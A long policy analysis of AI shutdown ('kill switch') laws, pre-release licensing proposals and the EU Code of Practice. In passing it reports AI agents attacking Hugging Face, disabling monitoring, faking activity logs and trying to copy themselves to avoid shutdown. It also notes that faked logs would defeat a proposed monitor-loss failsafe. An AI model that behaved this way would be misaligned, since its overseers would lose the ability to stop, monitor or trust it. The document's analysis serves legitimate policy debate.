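No test can prove that a model is safe, so some legislators want to make sure that someone can stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. A "kill switch" law can require a developer to be able to shut down its own model, let the government order a shutdown, or both. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have let any official order a shutdown directly. In June 2026 the federal government in effect forced two of Anthropic's models offline, although no law required Anthropic to be able to shut them down.

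Both powers depend on where the model is running. A developer can stop a training run, its staff's use of a model and its customers' access because it controls the computers involved, but it can't stop a copy that someone else has downloaded.

### SB 1047's full-shutdown clause

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied the shutdown duty to training and to any copy of a model "controlled by a developer". If a company ran a model on its own servers and also published the weights, it would have needed a way to stop its own copies but not those a startup had downloaded.

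The bill tried to reach some of the other copies through cloud companies. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was using to train or run models. A cluster counted as large if it could perform 10^20 operations per second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. A cloud company could therefore have cut off a rival lab running a downloaded model on an enormous scale, but the clause would not have covered a startup running the same model on a few rented machines. The bill did not specify when a cloud company had to use this ability.

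Open-weight developers objected that a shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open release, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Early drafts gave them reason to worry by requiring a developer to keep the ability to shut a model down until it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. A developer that published the weights before then would have lost control of the copies.

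The objection is much weaker against the final text, which required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. The bill didn't define control, but it would be a stretch to argue that a company controls a file on a stranger's computer. Open-weight developers had more to fear from the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A court could have counted a developer's inability to recall a model as a reason its release was unreasonable.

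### From a duty to a disclosure

Senator Scott Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had no shutdown requirement when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. Wiener agreed to a committee amendment that would require a developer to disclose, in its safety protocol, whether it could fully shut down a model after a critical incident. The committee stressed that developers would not need to have this ability, and it limited the disclosure to developers that kept control of their models, since open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

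A developer with no way to shut down its model could have complied by saying so. That disclosure would still have been useful, and the bill's ban on misleading statements would have made it risky to claim that a shutdown switch worked when it didn't.

SB 53, as enacted, does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to disclose whether they can. Its closest requirement is that a large developer's framework describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can hold a developer to a statement there that it can shut down any model within an hour, but if the framework doesn't mention shutdown, there is no promise to enforce. Newsom's executive order of September 2026 did not change this, because it only asked officials and experts to study a kill switch, as CBS News reported. Their November proposal for an emergency power still needs legislation.

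### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would create both powers at the federal level. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the sponsors must have drafted it for other reasons.

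U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company doesn't have to be the developer, so a cloud provider that earned $500 million by hosting someone else's open-weight model could be covered. A company that only published weights for download probably would not be. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

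Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

1. stop a model from producing outputs;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky;
4. shut the model down.

The bill doesn't mention training. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists milder abilities among the requirements, such as reducing a model's computing power or moving its users to an earlier version. The department would have to consider requiring these but could decide not to.

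A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The term includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. The definition is far broader than SB 53's list of critical safety incidents. Read literally, it might cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug.

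The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence. If the Secretary of Homeland Security then concluded that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check that it had, for example by inspecting the site.

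The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. Minor violations corrected within 30 days would carry no penalty.

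The bill had not left the House Homeland Security Committee by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

| What the measure reaches | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
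|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer must be able to stop it | No duty | Not mentioned |
| Internal use | Developer must be able to stop it | No duty | Unclear for unreleased models |
| Public access | Developer must be able to end it | No duty | Company must be able to end it |
| Copies held by others | Only through large cloud operators | No duty | Only if a large commercial host runs them |
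| Government order | None, though the Attorney General could ask a court for one | None | Homeland Security can issue one after an incident |

### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face attack and the government's action against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably would not have applied to either event.

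An event is a covered incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the attack would have fallen outside the law entirely. Homeland Security could reasonably have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase.

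Broadband Breakfast adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. But the bill's wording could also cover unreleased models, because once a company qualifies by selling access to a large system, the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity".

The June action concerned a suspected way of bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. No one reported a death, a large loss, or the model pursuing a goal of its own. A weakness that someone might exploit is not obviously an incident that "has occurred", so the Secretary might have had no power to act.

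### Hosted models and released weights

Anthropic's response to a government directive in June suggests that a shutdown duty would be a small burden for the operator of a hosted model. The government had directed the company to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality. Anthropic evidently already had the ability to shut its models down, but if all the big companies do, requiring it won't improve safety much.

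The duty could add more for models used inside the company, because ending customers' access doesn't stop them. An agent working for a developer's own engineers may hold passwords, start other agents and run on many machines at once. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the Kill Switch Act, points to controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. A useful switch would have to work even if the model resisted it. The bill would have the government publish standards for shutting models down, but they would be voluntary, and it doesn't expressly require companies to test their switches.

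A developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. If a law exempts those copies, as SB 1047 did, its shutdown requirement leaves out the models that are hardest to control. If the law includes them, no one can lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. A shutdown requirement can't resolve this, because the only time to prevent harm from downloaded copies is before the weights are released. The exemption also gives a company a slight reason to prefer open release, since it has no duty to stop copies it no longer controls.

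### When other services depend on the model

Shutting down a model can hurt people who rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses one to help sort emergency patients, and the government orders its provider to shut it down. If the software switches automatically to an older model, the hospital may hardly notice, though the older model could make mistakes that the staff haven't learned to expect. If there is no replacement, the staff have to sort patients themselves with no warning. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about businesses.

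SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when carrying out a shutdown. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider that risk when writing its rules, but doesn't expressly require the Secretary to do so before issuing an order. The requirement that orders be proportionate to the incident may not be enough, since a proportionate order could still shut down a hospital's software.

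The June shutdown was a mild test of this problem. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier, so few organizations could have depended on it, and the company's other models stayed available. Even so, lawyers warned in National Law Review that businesses using Fable 5 could face interruptions, and advised them to find every internal tool that called the model. Shutting down a model that companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive. That is a good reason to require backups and allow partial restrictions. It doesn't justify having no way to shut the model down, because a model that hospitals depend on could itself malfunction.

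### Mistaken and political orders

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government's power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The best evidence for his worry is again the June order. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws, according to the company's statement in The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted that the military not use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

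The government lifted the restrictions by 1 July, nearly three weeks after they began. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government still had not told the company why it had imposed them. This doesn't prove retaliation, since the account of the evidence is Anthropic's own and officials may have had reasons they couldn't disclose. But an outsider can't tell a justified order from a mistaken or vindictive one.

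Supporters can answer that the June order shows why a statute is needed, because the government could already force a model offline and did so using export rules that Congress had not written for that purpose. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a defined incident, consultation with other officials and a report to Congress, and it would provide a route to court. However, the Act would add a new power without stopping a future administration from using export rules again.

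Its safeguards also have gaps. The definition of an incident is broad enough that a hostile official could probably find one at any large AI company. The department could then, without a judge's prior approval, order the company to suspend particular accounts it considered likely to break the law or even the company's own terms of service. The report to Congress has no deadline. Having orders expire soon unless the government persuaded a court to extend them would reduce the danger from a bad order without slowing the response to a real emergency.

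### Incidents nobody has noticed

A developer can't shut down a model to stop an attack it doesn't know about. In July, OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity, according to HotHardware, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack before the two companies shared what they had found. The ability to shut the agents down would have helped only if OpenAI had understood what was happening soon enough to use it. A government order would usually come even later, because officials would often depend on the company's report. Under the Kill Switch Act, the 15 days would start only when the company became aware of the incident, and the July attack lasted about two and a half days.

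Thierer's other objection is more persuasive here. He told Reason that a mandate could create "a false baseline of safety", where companies meet the requirement and do nothing more. A company could spend heavily on a reliable switch and too little on the monitoring needed to know when to use it.

Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring agents to stop automatically if they lose contact with the monitoring system, so that disabling the monitor would trigger a shutdown instead of preventing one. This rule would not catch an agent that left the monitor running and fed it false records, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July when they faked their activity logs. It would also cause false alarms, which would give engineers a reason to switch the safeguard off.

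## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing requires a developer to get the state's approval before it acts, whereas a shutdown order comes after a model is already running. Under every lighter duty, including SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, a developer can go ahead unless someone stops it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose SB 1047 and a licensing law both tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, and the tests were consistent with anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to convince a court that the risk was unreasonable. These tests would probably not have been enough, so the developer could have released the model. Under the licensing law, the developer would have to show that the risk was acceptable. The tests wouldn't be enough for that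 either, so the developer couldn't release the model.

Results this unclear seem to be common. Anthropic said in 2026 that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Moving the burden of proof to the developer could therefore determine whether many models are released, and it would block some safe models along with the dangerous ones.

### The company, the training run and the release

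A state could license the company, the training run or the release. Just as banks need a charter before they open, an AI company might have to show that it has competent managers and good security. A training licence would require the developer to get permission before building a model. Release approval would resemble the Food and Drug Administration's review of a new drug.

Licensing AI usually means requiring approval before release, which does not address the risks of internal use. OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

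A training licence would apply early enough to cover internal tests, but officials would have to judge the model before it exists. They could check the developer's security and testing plans, but would mostly have to guess what the model could do. A company licence would also cover internal work, though it would reveal little about whether a particular model is dangerous.

### From Altman's testimony to the Hawley bill

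Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license AI development above a certain capability level and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, but the proposal never became law.

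Five other senators introduced a narrower bill in late 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes a new Commerce Department office that would have made sure evaluations took place before deployment.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and, on request, provide the materials the department needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. No one could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

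The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the tests produced very poor results. It also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify whether a developer must wait for them to finish, so officials might be able to delay a release by asking for more material. It defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, and the ban therefore doesn't cover internal use.

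The testing is mainly meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The reasoning resembles the argument for starting with transparency, except that the government would collect the evidence itself instead of relying on tests the companies chose. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation.

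The bill had not moved beyond its first committee referral by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. A broader AI draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office contains the same section headings, so the idea may return in another bill.

### The bills of 2026

The Trump administration reportedly considered mandatory approval in May 2026, but the president's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

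Several members of Congress want to make the government's access compulsory. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill that would require government tests of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release. They would not need its approval or have to fix what it found, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In September, Warner tried to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

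The American AI Security Act comes closer to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the burden of proof would move to the developer for at most 60 days unless the NSA finished its review.

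A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would license AI companies and the development and release of their models. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and that each advanced model would need approval before release. Development of the most powerful systems would stop until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. It remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

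Other proposals would let the government block a dangerous model without requiring permission for ordinary ones. The FRONTIER Act does this, and so does the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The EU's power to restrict a model also takes effect only when officials act.

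| Proposal | What the developer must do before release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline (2023) | Get a company licence | The company may not develop covered models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Take part in government testing | Release seems to be allowed |
| Warner's bill (July 2026) | Give the NSA 21 days' access | Release is allowed |
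| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Get a charter and approval for the model | Release is forbidden |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Submit to NSA review and carry out its recommendations | Release is allowed after the deadline |

### Harm that no penalty can undo

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, is the best-known academic case for licensing. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them. Because penalties come after the fact, it suggested that a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, might be necessary. It did not call for immediate licensing of every large model, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive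 burdens.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model once it is released, which is a strong reason to check it beforehand. This reason is weaker for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw. But a terrorist might get what he needs from a hosted model within hours, before the developer withdraws it.

Penalties also work badly when the harm would exceed the company's assets, or when nobody would be left to collect them. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), argued that rules imposed in advance have an advantage when the person causing the harm couldn't pay for it, and that liability has an advantage when that person understands the risk better than the regulator does. Frontier developers seem to fit both descriptions, so his analysis doesn't favor either approach overall, but it suggests that licensing makes more sense for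 harms too large for any company to pay for and for dangers that government specialists understand well, such as nuclear weapons.

This argument supports any rule that works before harm occurs, including audits and a duty of care that officials can enforce early. A licence also requires someone outside the company to decide whether a model can be released. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement. Its auditors would assess whether a developer reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill still leaves the release decision with developers, who have a strong incentive to release.

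### Expertise, delay and political control

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, argues for the opposite burden of proof. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, he wrote that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. That rule works well for most inventions, because society can correct mistakes after they happen, but much worse if one mistake could kill thousands of people, the case licensing advocates have in mind.

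Another objection is that the government doesn't know enough to decide. Dean Ball cites last summer's restrictions on new models, which had no clear standard for approval. Better staffing would only partly help. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that "do not yet exist". An approval office would need those methods even more than an auditor would, because an auditor could report that the evidence was inconclusive, while the office would have to approve or reject the model.

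Gottheimer would have the NSA do the review, since private testers lack the security clearances to replace a government one. This is persuasive for cyberattacks, which the agency knows well, but less so for the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. MeriTalk doesn't list that risk among the dangers the NSA would review.

Delays would also be harmful. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and AI companies release new flagship models much more often than that. A 60-day limit is less disruptive, but Gottheimer's bill would also require a review after substantial modifications. If a company discovered a serious weakness and retrained the model to fix it, the safer version might have to wait for approval while the dangerous one stayed in use. A good law would exempt urgent repairs. Officials may also be too cautious, since the public will blame them for approving a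 model that causes a disaster but probably won't notice when a useful model arrives late.

I think political control is the most serious objection.

A licensing law would let an official punish a company by leaving its application unanswered, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require the official to issue an order and defend it. The Trump administration forced Anthropic's models offline in June. If it could also refuse the company licences, it would gain much more power over how Anthropic designed its models and whom it served.

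Deadlines, published criteria and appeals to a judge would reduce this danger. But automatic approval after a deadline lets through dangerous models that officials didn't have time to examine.

### Who asked for licences, and when

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A licensing requirement could keep smaller competitors out even if officials were honest. A $20 million application would cost 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 4 percent for one earning $500 million.

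The positions companies took in 2023 partly fit this theory. OpenAI had the leading model when Altman asked for licences, and Microsoft, its main investor, endorsed licensing for the most capable models the same month. IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and Google wanted existing agencies to do most of the regulating. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. However, Altman told the senators he didn't want to slow down small startups, and Meta, which gave its models away, had its own commercial reason to oppose a rule that would be hard on open models.

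Later events fit the theory less well. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that European-style prior approval would be "disastrous". If licensing had been an obvious way to protect OpenAI's lead, the company would probably have kept asking for it. Perhaps it now feared foreign competitors more than domestic startups, or perhaps it saw that a friendlier administration wouldn't demand much. Either way, such a convenient change is a good reason not to treat a company's support for a rule as evidence that the rule is wise.

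Anthropic's recent proposal deserves the same suspicion. In October 2026 the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill. A spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

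The burden of proof would stay with the government, and the standard of proof would be high. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the draft would bar every other department from suspending a model. Anthropic, which lost access to two of its own models in June, would clearly benefit from that, but so would any company that fell out with an administration. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

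The draft would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". There is a contradiction only if the proposed federal law is weak, which is the point in dispute. Regulatory capture now seems more likely to come through a mild national law that displaces stricter state laws than through a licence that keeps startups out.

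### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying the main rules to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, instead of to models that cross a computing threshold. Computing thresholds are becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, and many risks come from how a company operates, including how well it protects its model weights and how it uses unreleased models.

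A regulator that supervised the company could have examined OpenAI's testing environment before the July attack, whereas an office that only approved releases would have had no reason to. Supervising companies would also mean that developers didn't have to wait for permission each time they improved a model. Regulating companies is therefore a plausible middle course between SB 53 and licensing, though it leaves open how strict the rules should be. Companies above the same spending threshold could be required to publish a framework or to hold a licence.

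Lawmakers and companies have taken up parts of the idea. SB 53 combines a computing threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research costs exceed $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The research-cost test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which SB 53's main duties would miss. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have auditors assess a very large developer's framework, governance and risk monitoring.

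A small company that made a dangerous model by cheaply copying a leading one might spend far too little to fall under the rules. If such companies became common, the government would need to be able to replace the spending threshold, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended.

Supervision also depends on officials being willing to act. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in its own review that, before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, especially if its strongest penalty were to revoke a company's licence and hospitals and banks used that company's models every day.

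## The EU Code of Practice as a more prescriptive model

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, already supervises frontier developers by enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Most leading developers have promised to meet those rules by following the Code of Practice. The Code requires much more of developers than SB 53 does, but they still decide how much risk is acceptable.

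### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 of the Act sets binding duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the EU's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act has no revenue test.

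Article 55 doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code that would fill in the detail, and the AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Under Article 55, as published on the Future of Life Institute's website, providers may rely on a code to show that they comply until a formal European standard exists. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its objectives in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

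A company that follows the Code could therefore still break the Act. The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, and failing to follow the Code does not automatically count as a violation of it.

Article 55 still applies in full to a company that doesn't sign the Code, and requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest doing this by comparing the company's own measures with the Code's, and warn that the company may receive more requests for information than a signatory would. So the Code is likely to be the benchmark even for companies that don't sign it.

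Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI's omission makes little difference to catastrophic risk, because the Safety and Security chapter is the one that covers it. Of the five companies Brookings named as covered by SB 53, only Meta has signed no part of the Code.

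The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These include OpenAI's o3, which the experts who led the drafting gave as one example of the models the chapter was meant to cover. Newer models have since replaced o3 and its contemporaries at the frontier, which makes the delay less important.

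### What a signatory has to do

The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begins with a safety framework, as SB 53 does. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need at each level of danger, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. At least once a year, it must check whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

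The company next identifies the risks its model could pose. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and develop scenarios in which each risk could cause harm.

The company must then evaluate the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". These include open-ended testing, which may reveal abilities nobody thought to look for. The company must also estimate how likely and severe each harm is, but the estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

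The most important step is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it must apply them with a safety margin. Suppose it tests whether its model helps novices grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Without the model, 5 percent succeed. The company sets its tier at 20 percent, and 17 percent succeed with the model's help. That is below the tier, but the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. With a safety margin of 5 percentage points, the company has to treat the model as having reached the tier.

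The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. In this example, it would need the safeguards its framework requires at that tier, and if the risk were still unacceptable, it would have to add more or hold the model back. This rule covers development and internal use as well as release. However, the Code does not specify the 20 percent or the 5 points, so a company that chose a margin of 2 points could have treated the same model as below the tier.

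The Code requires safeguards to hold up against people who try to get around them. The company must also decide which kinds of attacker to protect the model from, including its own staff, and secure the model against them. These security requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Before release, the company writes a report for the AI Office on the model and its risks. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. With these samples, an official can check whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was badly designed.

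A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so officials may not see most of the evidence until three weeks after release.

The Code also requires a company to have independent outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

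The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if nobody is hurt), 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

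### Compared with SB 53

The table compares the Code, together with the Act behind it, with SB 53's duties for large developers.

| | EU Code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models presumed to have systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue |
| What the framework must contain | Measurable risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, forecasts and reasons | The developer's approach to ten topics |
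| Who sees the framework | The AI Office, unredacted; the public may get a summary | The public, with redactions |
| Who sees the test results | The AI Office | The public, in summary |
| What must happen before release | A full risk assessment, a finding that the risks are acceptable, and usually outside evaluation | Publication of a transparency report |
| Release of a model the company considers too risky | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the company's framework forbids it |
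| Incident deadlines | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What the regulator can do | Demand information, evaluate the model, order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company | Sue for a penalty |
| Largest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

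California's law is stronger on public disclosure. The Code requires companies to publish no more than summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "as necessary". The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework because both the framework and the system card were public. If those documents had gone only to the AI Office, a watchdog group would have had to rely on officials to notice the problem.

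The EU's fines are far larger than California's. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that 3 percent would be $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to collect the same amount.

Suppose that company could save $50 million by releasing a model without the safeguards its framework promised. Under SB 53, it would save money even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty for one violation. In Europe, if the missing safeguards also violated the Act, it would lose money on average once the chance of a maximum fine exceeded 1 in 12. But the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so companies may think their chance of paying a maximum fine is much lower.

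An order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost a company more than the fine, and SB 53 doesn't give California the power to order a withdrawal.

### How prescriptive is it?

The Code is more prescriptive than SB 53 about how companies manage risk, but it lets them choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, makes the same distinction. Companies have to define their accepted level of risk in advance, and CSET thinks this prevents them from relaxing it when they are about to release a model.

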